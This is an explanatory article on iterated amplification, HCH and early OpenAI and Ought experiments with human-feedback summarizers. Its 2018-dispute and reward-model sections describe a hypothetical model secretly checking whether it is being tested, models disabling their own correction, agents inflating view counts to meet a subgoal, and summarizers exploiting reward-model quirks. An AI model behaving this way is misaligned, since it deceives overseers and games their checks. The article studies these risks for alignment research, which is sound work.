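# Models trained on human feedback as helpers in early amplification experiments: book summarization (2021) and self-critique (2022)

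## What amplification asks of the human at each step (2016–2018)

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers into one. The next model learns to reproduce that combined answer. The idealized version is a thought experiment called HCH, in which a trustworthy person answers hard questions by consulting copies of themselves. Two OpenAI experiments offer early evidence about how much of the person's role a trained language model can take over, and how well it does the job. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarize novels piece by piece, supervised by people who had not read the whole books. A year later, OpenAI researchers trained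 models to critique summaries so that people could judge the summaries better.

### HCH

Paul Christiano, who later co-managed the team behind the book summarizer, works on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. He described HCH in a blog post of 29 January 2016 and reposted it on the forum LessWrong as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which is what the letters stand for. In the post, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on.

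Write H(Q; M) for the answer that Hugh gives to question Q when he may put further questions to a machine M. The definition is then a single line:

HCH(Q) = H(Q; HCH)

HCH appears on both sides, so the line works as a definition only if the questions run out somewhere. A version with limited depth avoids the problem:

HCH₀(Q) = H(Q), with no machine at all

HCHₙ₊₁(Q) = H(Q; HCHₙ)

One reader of the post asked how the recursion ends, and another, Vaniver, replied that it depends on what Hugh does. If he passes each question on unchanged, the recursion goes on forever and nobody does any work. If he answers what he can and asks the machine only about smaller parts of the rest, answers get passed back up. Christiano agreed that when the questions do not shrink, many different machines satisfy the definition, and some of them may be bad. Another commenter, cousin_it, gave the example of a "universal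 answer" that persuades whichever Hugh reads it to return the same answer.

Christiano offered HCH as the best precise specification he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", but granted that it had plenty of problems. In a later variant, strong HCH, the copies can also write to one another directly and share an external memory. Alex Zhu (2018) explains this variant in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary of Christiano's program with which Christiano had no major disagreements.

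Suppose someone asks Hugh whether n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. He doesn't see the answer, but he knows that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. So he asks his machine whether n³ − n is always even, and whether it is always a multiple of 3. The copy asked about evenness needs no help, because n³ and n are either both odd or both even, so their difference is even. The copy asked about multiples of 3 is stuck, so it asks whether n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), and whether every run of three consecutive whole numbers contains a multiple of 3. Two copies on the third level say yes, one after multiplying out the brackets and the other after observing that every third number is a multiple of 3. The copy above them concludes that n³ − n is always a multiple of 3, and Hugh at the top concludes that it is always divisible by 6. Each of the five Hughs involved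 wrote at most a line or two.

How much a larger tree could achieve is guesswork. cousin_it proposed a tree with ten levels, in which each person gets one day to think and can ask ten questions. Christiano thought this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could pass pointers to one another, but said that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Such a tree would have 1 + 10 + … + 10⁹ people, or about 1.1 billion person-days of work, but each person would have only one day to understand and work on the problem.

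### From the tree to a training procedure

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned the idea of hiring a billion copies of one person, which is impossible in practice, into a way of training a model. They wanted to train models for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where a person can neither demonstrate the right behavior nor tell good behavior from bad. The usual workaround is to measure something easier, such as users' reported satisfaction, but they warned that a system that maximizes this measure may learn to manipulate the users.

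Their procedure starts with a person H and a model A₀ that answers at random. In each round the person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, and the next model learns to give the same answers:

Aₙ₊₁ learns to reproduce H(Q; Aₙ)

In the example about n³ − n, A₀ is useless, so the person can answer only the questions that need no help, such as the one about three consecutive numbers. A₁ learns those answers. With copies of A₁ the person can now settle whether n³ − n is always a multiple of 3, and A₂ learns to answer that question in one go. With copies of A₂ the person can answer the original question, and A₃ learns to do so alone. If each model learned its lesson perfectly, A₁ would equal HCH₀, A₂ would equal HCH₁, and so on up. (The numbered rounds are a simplification. Christiano and colleagues updated the model continually, so that it chased a target which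 moved as it improved.)

Christiano and colleagues also pointed out that the finished model does not contain the tree of subquestions. The tree is used to produce training data, and the model may reach the same answers another way. The method therefore takes less work to use, since one model replaces an enormous team, but nobody can assume that the model reasons in the steps that people approved.

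The scheme thus always meant trained models to answer the subquestions. But a model can enter the tree in two quite different places. It can replace everything below the person, as the copies of Aₙ do: the person still decides what to ask, reads the replies and writes the answer. Or it can replace the person. Christiano and colleagues did this too, to save human effort. They recorded every decision that H made, meaning each subquestion and each final answer, and trained a separate model, H′, to predict those decisions. H′ then worked with copies of the main model to produce most of the training data. They expected H′ to need far fewer examples than the main model, since it had to learn only how to pick subquestions and combine replies. (In their own experiments, on toy algorithmic problems, a hand-written program played the part of H.)

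The distinction disappears in HCH, because Hugh fills both roles, but it matters a good deal in a real experiment. A model below the person needs to give correct and usable answers, and the person can still reject a bad one, whereas a model in the person's place determines what counts as a good answer. Christiano and colleagues wanted a human in that place because no external score guides the learning, and the objective exists only in the way the person coordinates the copies. They suggested, though, that a very sophisticated model might take over even the task of identifying useful subquestions.

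### Four duties of a node

A node is one point in the tree, where a person or a model answers one question, with or without answers from the nodes below. Whoever answers has four duties: to divide the question, to answer small questions, to combine and check the answers received, and to stay honest and helpful throughout. This list is an interpretation of Christiano's post, the amplification paper and Zhu's FAQ, none of which sets it out, and it serves here as a standard for judging the later experiments.

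Dividing a question takes judgment, because the parts must be easier than the whole and their answers must combine to answer it. In the amplification paper, the person picks subquestions one at a time, so each can depend on the earlier replies. Zhu mentions Go as a task that divides well, since a tree of people can search through moves and countermoves. Image recognition is harder to divide, although people can ask about particular visual features. Translation is harder still, because people can translate without being able to explain how. Zhu reports Christiano's view that at some point one probably has to rely on a statistical regularity, that X commonly leads to Y, without dividing it further. Three years later, Wu and colleagues still called it an open question how far natural tasks can be divided.

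The people answering the small questions at the bottom of the tree need enough knowledge between them to support the answers above. Zhu considers a person who knows no calculus and has to work out how to build a rocket. He doubts that the plain tree could do it. He thinks a strong HCH might, with its members working like ants in a colony to accumulate knowledge in the shared memory, but he is unsure of the details. Similarly, a model's training questions must include every kind of subquestion that will come up, as well as the questions that people care about for their own sake. Christiano and colleagues left this to the system's designer.

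A node has to apply the standard of quality when it combines and checks replies. Combining them usually involves value judgments as well as facts, so merely pasting them together is not enough. Zhu gives a case in which every part of an organization does its own work well and the result is still wrong. The operator wants more revenue for YouTube. One group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal, and a second group, which does not know what the views are for, delivers them by counting each view three times. The error is a mismatch between the subgoal and the goal, which the node that assigned the subgoal is best placed to notice.

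Christiano's post makes honesty a condition of its hope for amplification. It says the system may reflect the person's enlightened judgment at least when the person is "suitably prudent and wise". He thought a more guarded person would make the system less capable, and he left open whether a prudent person could have both safety and capability. Zhu explains the worry through delegation: if a well-meaning assistant delegates to another, who delegates to a third, and so on, then by default the assistant a hundred layers down has a badly distorted version of the original wish. Christiano's proposed remedy is corrigibility, which Zhu glosses as alignment together with extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. A corrigible assistant asks when it is unsure what its principal would approve of. Christiano suspects that this disposition has a simple core, and that an agent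 with some of it will want more. Zhu writes that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his entire agenda if this turned out to be false.

### Why honesty must hold at every node

A change to the earlier example shows that one dishonest reply can make the final answer false. Suppose Hugh is asked whether n³ − n is always divisible by 12. He asks one copy whether it is always a multiple of 3 and another whether it is always a multiple of 4. The second copy should say no, since n = 2 gives 6, but it says yes and attaches a plausible proof. Hugh combines the two replies by a sound rule and reports a falsehood. He could have caught the error here by trying n = 2. In a tree meant for questions that no single person can grasp, there may be no such easy test, and the people above the node that gave the false answer see only that answer.

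Random errors are the manageable part of the problem. Zhu describes reliability amplification, a technique that combines agents that are each right, say, 80% of the time into a group that is almost always right. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of three such agents is right about 90% of the time, and adding more agents raises the figure further. The technique depends on this independence, but some errors come from the input. Zhu's example is a "weirdly compelling argument" that causes a group of otherwise well-behaved agents to "go insane" or to work against the operator's wishes. Asking more copies of the same person or model does not help much then, because they all read the same argument and tend to fail in the same way.

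Such inputs matter even if they are rare. In the ten-level tree of 1.1 billion nodes, a flaw that appears on one question in a million would appear about 1,100 times. The questions also come from other nodes, which may have gone wrong, so good behavior on the questions people ordinarily ask does not guarantee good behavior inside the tree. Christiano used the term "security amplification" for the attempt to shrink the set of inputs that can make the whole system fail. In 2018 he listed it as an unsolved problem, along with the wider question of how to combine agents to make them more capable without introducing misaligned behavior.

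### The 2018 dispute over trained stand-ins

Christiano hoped that training could produce a model fit to occupy a node. According to Zhu, imitation gets a new model started, but most of the assurance that it is fit has to come from reinforcement learning, in which a stronger supervisor (many copies of the previous model, with a human) rewards behavior it approves of. At random times, the supervisor examines the model's reasons at great length and severely penalizes any deception, which Zhu compares to a tax audit.

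Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not believe it. Earlier that year, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he had objected that he could see no concrete setup in which all the parts of the scheme worked at once. In the comments under Zhu's FAQ, he said where he expected the scheme to fail.

Yudkowsky's main objection was to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which adjusts a model's internal numbers bit by bit to reduce its error on examples. He expected it to produce a model that mostly does what the examples call for but also has "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary to people but make the model do something else. Image classifiers already had this weakness, and he thought more computing power would not fix it. He also pointed to natural selection, which optimized for reproductive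 fitness but produced humans who want many other things. So he doubted the first trained stand-in, and he doubted even more that flawed stand-ins could train better ones.

He also thought that deference to an overseer is unnatural for a mind. A model that stays deferential as it grows more capable would be like a brilliant reasoner who keeps believing that 51 (3 × 17) is prime, even when the belief harms it. Such a mind may be possible, but he did not expect training on human-labeled examples to find it. And he doubted that people could check a model's thinking step by step, because much of intelligence never appears in words. Someone who can talk about Go but cannot get better by playing it lacks an ability whose absence would not show up in a transcript.

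Christiano replied that he was not relying on an exact copy of the intended behavior. If the system produces strange inputs, researchers can train it on those inputs and continue. He worried about a small number of failures in which a model disables the mechanism that would have corrected it. He therefore aimed for a model that never fails catastrophically and stays well away from anything irreversible, which he thought might be much easier than getting every detail right. The scheme also did not have to work on the first try, since researchers could run many experiments on small systems whose failures do no great harm. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that the same alignment methods would keep working as AI systems grow, and believed Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that they would not.

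Others questioned Christiano about the margin of safety. One commenter argued that splitting a large job into many small decisions gives little protection when a single model makes all of them, since its mistakes will tend to occur together. Another pointed out that a supervisor that performs well on average may still miss the one flaw that matters in the model it is training. Christiano replied that searching for such flaws should be a large part of the supervisor's work, perhaps half, so that a supervisor that kept failing at it would not count as performing well on average. Another comment described a hypothetical model that devotes 99% of its thinking to good behavior and a well-hidden 1% to working out whether it is still being tested. Christiano agreed that this was the threat to defend against, and that tools for inspecting a model's internals would be useless if they could not detect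 such a thought.

Despite the tone of the exchange, Christiano agreed that anyone who could combine agents safely could also build a safe AI without amplification, at enormous expense, and that this was a good reason to expect amplification to be hard. He guessed that about half of the disagreement came from this issue, and the other half from whether anything like gradient descent can provide a worst-case guarantee. Neither man had much evidence on the second question in 2018. Christiano's appeal to small experiments is reasonable within limits, and it is the best argument for taking a book summarizer seriously as evidence. An experiment on summaries can measure how often a trained model errs in a node, but it provides little evidence about failures so rare or well hidden that no labeler ever sees them.

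### The training methods in brief

OpenAI's later experiments started from pretrained language models, which are neural networks that have learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Such a model can write fluently about almost any subject, but it has not yet been trained for the specific task. The book summarizer was built from models in the GPT-3 family.

Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to teach the task. Researchers pay trained labelers to write examples of the desired output, and the model learns to predict what they wrote. This is a form of supervised learning, and the quality of the examples roughly limits how well the model can do.

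Comparisons carry a different kind of information, because people can often tell which of two summaries is better without being able to write a good one quickly. Labelers choose between two outputs, y₁ and y₂, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each a score r such that the difference in scores predicts the choice:

log-odds that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = r(y₁) − r(y₂)

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates outputs and adjusts itself so as to score higher. Left alone, it may wander into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Wu and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drift from the starting model. In its usual form the model maximizes, on average,

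r(y) − β × log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the current model gives to output y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets how strictly the penalty binds. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence the common name "KL penalty".

Christiano's 2016 post distinguished two variants of HCH. In one, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting the algorithm. In the other, an algorithm seeks the output that the person, with the algorithm's help, would rate most highly. He suspected that the second variant, but not the first, could match the full ability of the underlying learner. Training for high ratings also gives a model more incentive to tell people what they like to hear, which can make it less honest. The 2021 book summarizer was trained in both ways, first with behavioral cloning and then with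 RLHF. The 2022 critique models were trained only with supervised learning, on human-written examples and human judgments.

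## People, toy programs and the first summarizers in the role (2018–2020)

Before OpenAI trained a model to summarize books, researchers had tried both hand-written programs and hired people as the nodes of a tree. These are a fairer standard for the later models than Hugh, the ideal person in HCH, though neither was much like him.

### A program in the person's place

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial problems. In each, the model answered questions about a large set of facts it was given. One problem concerned a permutation σ, a rule that rearranges the numbers from 1 to 64. The model had to compute where a number x ends up after k applications of the rule, written σᵏ(x), for any k below 64. The others included finding the shortest path between two points in a network and finding the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables.

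The program that stood in for the person could look up a single application of the rule, and the result was always right. It split longer questions in half:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find σ¹⁰(x), for example, the program queries the model for σ⁵(x), gets y, and then queries it for σ⁵(y). The program can answer questions with k = 2 or 3 from lookups alone, so the model learns those first. Four rounds of halving reduce even k = 63 to 3.

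The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a comparison model trained directly on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It also needed far less guidance. Amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per task, because the stand-in model H′ took over most of the program's work, whereas direct training took tens of millions of correct examples. If something similar holds for real tasks, a person would need to give fewer demonstrations, and these would only have to show how to divide the work.

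Errors built up from level to level. A node that needs two answers, each right 99% of the time, will be right only about 98% of the time. For the shortest-path problem, the researchers wrote a check into the program. It asks for the first point on the path from x to y and returns a question mark if that point isn't next to x. This catches an impossible answer, but not a neighboring point that lies on a longer path.

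Christiano and colleagues said their experiments did not show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn to divide them. The program could always split the question correctly and had no incentive to mislead anyone. They argued that people could do the same because organizations often outperform individuals, and copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees. The copies have no office politics, can work one after another, and need to do only slightly better than a single copy for training to make progress. But employees usually spend months or years learning what their organization is doing, whereas a person in a large tree may see only one question and a few lines of text.

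### People who see only a fragment

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, studied whether people can work under those conditions. In its first experiments, which Ought (2018) described in a year-end update, groups of seven to ten people worked on reading-comprehension questions, mostly from the SAT, a US college admission test. In most sessions, each person had about 90 seconds at a time. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours. The sessions lasted only an hour, so the groups finished few questions, although Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

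Ought also tried a relay, in which each participant worked on a mathematical or programming puzzle for ten minutes and then left notes for the next. The participants solved four of 40 puzzles in about 47 hours of work. Ought regarded all of this mainly as practice in running such experiments and was reluctant to draw conclusions about whether dividing the work is feasible.

In 2019 Ought had participants divide up the work of deciding which of two answers was better, instead of the work of answering a question. Its *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku, and splitting up any interesting task had required enormous trees of subtasks. Also, when a model cannot imitate its examples perfectly, training it requires a way to tell which of its attempts are better. Examples alone do not settle that, but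 a comparison does, and it can serve as a reward.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions, each of which went to another judge, who also had to choose between an honest answer and a deceptive one. The experts could not misquote the review.

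In one of these trees, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had also expected players to discover good ways of questioning the experts as they played, but many of the strategies they found suited only album reviews or the rules of this game. Ought's staff struggled to find better ones. Dividing a question well, the first step at each node, was difficult even for people who worked on it for months. Ought said it had not yet shown the method to be reliable.

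### Judging one step of an argument

For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used a much smaller task. An Ought employee read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they could judge true or false with at least 90% confidence. The employee then built the best available argument for the claim from quotations and, in the deeper version, subclaims. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

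The judges had not read the Ebert review, which could be 5,000 characters long. Each judge saw one step of the argument, with at most a few hundred characters of the review, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true given the evidence shown. At least four people judged every step. If their combined estimate for any step fell below a threshold, the whole claim counted as false.

| Argument | Text each judge saw besides the claim | Accuracy | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted |
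|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (depth 0) | None | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| Quotations (depth 1) | Up to 400 characters | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| Subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | Up to 600 characters | 69% | 91% | 42% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of about 51%, so the first row is close to chance. The other two are modestly better than chance, but they are probably inflated because Ought chose the rule for combining estimates after seeing the data, separately for each depth. At depth 2, the chosen rule rejected a claim if roughly the most skeptical judge of any step put its probability below 23%. Three other settings Ought reported for the same trees gave accuracies between 55% and 67%.

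Ought also said the results do not establish a difference between depth 1 and depth 2. This matters more than the exact percentages, because the case for HCH depends on deeper trees doing better than shallow ones. Even a clear improvement would have been hard to interpret, because some judges at depth 2 had more text to read.

Ought then looked at individual mistakes, using an intermediate setting that accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. For 8 of the 9 false claims, the judges had failed to notice that necessary evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims linked the excitement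 to the political statement. The opposing expert could answer only with quotations, so had no way to point out this gap in the argument.

Another claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats" to comment on their immaturity as adults. Someone who had read the whole review would have known they were adults, since one was a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered and hard to fit into a 200-character quotation.

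The rejected true claims often had the same problem in reverse, since a critic can make it clear over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments also contributed in 8 of the 12 cases. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false.

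The participants were cooperative and the task was easy. Ought's staff had picked claims because they suited a shallow tree, and the inferences from the text were short. The judges' errors came mostly from combining and checking, where the person at a node has to notice what is missing from the material they receive. Some steps were too complicated for the small amount of text that came with them.

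Later experiments on whether arguments help judges have had mixed results. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found no benefit, but in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges reached 88% accuracy with language models as the debaters, compared with 60% without their help.

### Summaries trained on people's choices

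The first model that could plausibly do a node's job on ordinary prose came from a project that didn't split tasks into a tree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. They first used behavioral cloning on 123,169 posts and the short summaries their writers had added. Paid labelers then made about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. Finally, they optimized the summarizer against the reward model, with a KL penalty. OpenAI used the same sequence for the book summarizer a year later.

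Labelers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) to the Reddit authors' summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time. For the best model, with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 65% even after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries. Labelers also gave that model's summaries full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the Reddit authors' summaries.

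This was an advance, though the human standard was not very high. People who add a quick summary to their own post are not professional writers, and some leave out things a stranger would need to know. The comparisons were expensive to collect, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to spend the same amount on carefully written examples, so the experiment does not show that comparisons are a better use of a labeler's time than examples.

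The researchers also tested what happens when a model is optimized too heavily for reward, by training a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. With light optimization, labelers liked the summaries more. With further optimization, they liked the summaries less even though the reward model's scores kept rising, and eventually higher scores tended to go with worse summaries.

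The failures are easy to recognize. One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a misspelled, profane plea for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a dishonest roommate contain many of the same phrases. The summaries still convey the gist of the posts, but the model had learned a style that the reward model overrated and used it for everything. These samples came from a model with a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 for the two models that the researchers used.

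Yudkowsky had predicted in 2018 that trained models would go wrong on some odd inputs. The reward model did, and optimizing against it exposed those inputs without anyone looking for them. This does not mean the same thing must happen in a large tree, since here a person could see the problem at a glance and the KL penalty kept it under control. But both safeguards depend on someone being able to judge the finished summary. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to move on to tasks where people cannot easily judge the output, and suggested training models to help with the evaluation.

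### Why researchers wanted models in the nodes

The most obvious reason was the amount of work involved. A tree of people needs human labor at every node each time it answers a question, and Ought's trees needed far more labor than one person reading the text. Stiennon and colleagues also needed thousands of hours of human work, and training the larger model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days). But most of that work is done only once. The finished model can summarize a new post without another labeler, and many copies can run at once.

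Speed matters for a similar reason. Ought had to find participants, schedule their work and keep them from seeing too much of the same tree. Copies of a model have no working hours to schedule around, and each can start with no memory of the other questions. Ought planned to eventually automate all of its participants' work. Its early attempts were modest. A system built on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, split complicated factual questions into parts, searched Google for each part and got about 30% of the final answers right.

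People are also inconsistent. In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, two labelers comparing the same pair of summaries agreed 72% of the time, and even the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on a sample of comparisons. Using the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% but tripled the cost. A reward model gives the same summary the same score every time, and the larger reward model's preferences matched individual labelers' choices about as often as the labelers' choices matched one another.

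The reward model's mistakes are consistent too. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. Running the model again would not help, and a summarizer trained against it can learn to exploit its preference for longer summaries.

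## How the 2021 book summarizer divided work between program, model and person

A novel, unlike a Reddit post, was too long to fit into the input of the GPT-3 models that Wu and colleagues trained. The models could take in 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, or about 1,500 words, whereas the books, mostly fiction, averaged more than 100,000 words. The labelers had a similar problem, because reading a whole novel for every summary they judged would have taken too long. Wu and colleagues dealt with both problems by cutting each book into pieces, summarizing each piece, and then summarizing the summaries until only one remained.

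### From a book to a tree

In the general scheme that Wu and colleagues describe, a trained model given a task can either request the answer to a simpler task or respond, using any answers it has already received. Their example is a research report on ways to limit climate change. One subtask is to identify the most promising interventions, and a subtask below that is to work out how effective it would be to reduce food waste. The model makes its requests one at a time, as in the amplification paper.

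For books, a short program replaced the first of these operations. If a passage is short enough, the program passes it to the model to summarize. If not, the program cuts it into parts of similar length, gets a summary of each part by the same procedure, joins the summaries and passes them to the model to summarize. The program is designed to cut at blank lines and chapter breaks, but it doesn't always do so, and it doesn't take into account what the text is about.

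The resulting tree has leaf tasks at the bottom (height 0), where the model summarizes the book's own text, and composition tasks above them (height 1 or more), where it summarizes sets of lower-level summaries. An average book produces about 200 leaf tasks and 20 tasks at height 1, and the tree usually ends at height 3. The table's figure of three tasks at height 2 is an estimate based on dividing 20 summaries into groups of up to eight.

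| Height | Tasks in an average book | Input to each task | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 200 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | About 20 | 10–13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens |
| 2 | About 3 | Up to 8 summaries from height 1 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | 1 | The summaries from height 2 | 384 tokens |

The model writes about 224 summaries for one book, and roughly nine out of ten are leaves. Each step is meant to shorten the text five- to tenfold, or somewhat less near the top, where the model may have as few as two summaries to combine. Shorter works need smaller trees. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, a short account of OpenAI's demonstration page, the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 leaf summaries totaling 5,809 words, then seven summaries totaling 692 words, and finally one of 116 words.

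A passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense alone, so the program supplies earlier summaries from the same level of the tree. A model summarizing pages 5 and 6, for example, also receives the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues tried supplying the original text of the earlier pages instead, but this worked less well because so little of it fitted into the input.

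A leaf task has room for about ten earlier summaries of the maximum length, which cover roughly the previous 4,500 words of the book, so a leaf halfway through a long novel comes with no summary of the opening chapters. A height-1 task with 13 long summaries to combine has room for barely one earlier summary.

One model wrote all the summaries. Wu and colleagues first trained separate models for heights 0 and 1, but found that a single model worked better. This was easy to arrange because every task had the same form, with some earlier summaries, a text, and a request to shorten it. They trained models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

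### Training on one node at a time

During training, labelers could write or judge a summary of a whole book without reading the book. To collect a label, Wu and colleagues picked one node in a tree and ran their best current model on everything below it. A labeler then read the node's input text and either summarized it or chose the better of two summaries written by the model in training. Wu and colleagues used the labelers' summaries for behavioral cloning and the choices for RLHF, as in Stiennon and colleagues' work on Reddit posts.

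The labelers, many of whom had worked on the Reddit project, earned an hourly wage and often received detailed comments from a second labeler. Under their guidelines, they were to write summaries that covered the important points, were faithful to the passage and made sense without it. Higher in the tree, they were also to describe larger developments instead of listing events. They could mark a reader's uncertainty with a word such as "maybe" in square brackets.

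The earlier reward model had overrated longer summaries, so Wu and colleagues asked labelers to treat each summary's length as its budget and to decide which summary had made better use of its budget. A good 100-token summary could then beat a mediocre 200-token one, even if the longer one contained more information.

Reinforcement learning also treated each node separately. An episode, the span over which a model collects reward, consisted of one summary. The reward depended on that summary and the text it was based on, and was not passed to other nodes. Suppose the model summarizes the first chapter of a mystery and leaves out a muddy boot that later identifies the murderer. If the boot looked unimportant in that chapter, the model could still get a high reward for the leaf summary, and that reward would not fall if the final summary failed to explain how the murder was solved.

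This arrangement had advantages. A labeler could judge a node in minutes, and training did not have to identify which of 224 summaries had caused a bad result. Training also did not reward the model for writing a lower summary in a way that would influence the nodes above it, but this meant it did not reward the foresight expected of a person helping with a larger question.

Most reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty of β = 0.02 and lasted 150,000 to 200,000 episodes. Each run started from the latest model trained on written summaries, even when an earlier run of reinforcement learning had produced a better one. Wu and colleagues did this because reinforcement learning seemed to make the output less varied in unhelpful ways. At one point, the model began a large number of summaries with "[X] reflects".

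### Why training began at the leaves

Training moved up the tree in phases, starting with the "first leaves", the 10 to 13 passages at the start of a book whose summaries are the input to the first height-1 task. Once the model's summaries of these passages looked reasonable, Wu and colleagues added the height-1 task and called the combined set the "first subtree". In the last phase, they trained on nodes from the full tree. They had no formal test for when to start the next phase, and did so when the models seemed good enough at the earlier tasks.

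One reason for this order was to save the labelers' time, since there is little point in combining nonsensical summaries. The other was that a new version of the model changes its own inputs. For example, if labelers write and compare summaries based on the fifth version's leaf summaries, the sixth version learns from this data to combine the fifth version's summaries. But when the sixth version summarizes a book, it also writes the leaf summaries. If these are terser, or name the characters differently, the composition tasks will have inputs unlike those in its training data.

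Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. It gets worse higher in the tree, where the inputs have already passed through the new model more than once, and later in the book, where the model also wrote the earlier summaries that come with each task. In the full-tree phase, they prepared all the trees before reinforcement learning began, using the model that each run started from and sometimes reusing trees from older models.

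The researchers did not systematically measure the size of the effect, but they found that further rounds of training on the leaves generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1, so the change in inputs did not ruin performance there. Christiano and colleagues had met a version of the same problem in 2018. They had to keep retraining H′, the model that stood in for the person, because the main model's answers to it kept changing.

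### What a label cost

Labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to write a summary, but a task at a single node took only minutes. For a leaf, Wu and colleagues estimate 2.5 minutes to read the passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. They usually asked for three comparisons per passage to spread out the reading time, which brought the average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison. At nodes across the tree, writing one summary or making a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes in total.

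These figures explain the claim that collecting full-book summaries would have cost over 50 times as much per example, since 13 hours is 52 times 15 minutes. In the time labelers spent on about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons, they could have summarized at most 2,000 books. Labelers could have saved some reading by writing several summaries of each book, but Wu and colleagues found it difficult to get distinct summaries.

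However, this comparison is between a whole book and a single node, and a label at one node carries much less information about how to summarize a book. It also leaves out the work of filling in the rest of the tree. If people had written all 224 summaries for an average book, the 200 leaves would have taken nearly 22 hours at 6.5 minutes each, and the other summaries another 4 to 6 hours. That is about twice as long as reading the book and summarizing it directly. Wu and colleagues say that building the trees with people would have been prohibitively expensive. Models saved labor by writing the summaries below the node that a labeler was looking at.

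### Who did what

The program took over the first of a node's four duties, dividing the question, so no part of the system had to learn where to cut a book or what to ask about it. The program chooses the cuts partly at random, and their placement matters, since changing only the random seed produced considerably different summaries of the same book. A fixed program also limits what a node can find out. When an unfamiliar name turns up in chapter 20, Hugh could ask his machine who the character is and whether they have appeared before. The summarizer cannot send such a question back down the tree, and every subtask is the same request for a summary.

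The model answered the small questions by summarizing the passages at the leaves, and it combined the answers at every level above them. During training, it had both of the roles that a model can have in amplification. The current version worked below the labeler, preparing the material the labeler used, while the version in training learned to do what the labeler did or would prefer. In the finished system, the model did the work at every node without human involvement.

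A composition node received its summaries without the passages they came from, so it could detect a contradiction between two of them but could not check the book to see which was right. Similarly, during training, Wu and colleagues told labelers to judge each summary only against its direct input, even though the aim was to summarize the part of the book that the input covered. For a composition task, labelers were to treat the lower-level summaries as true.

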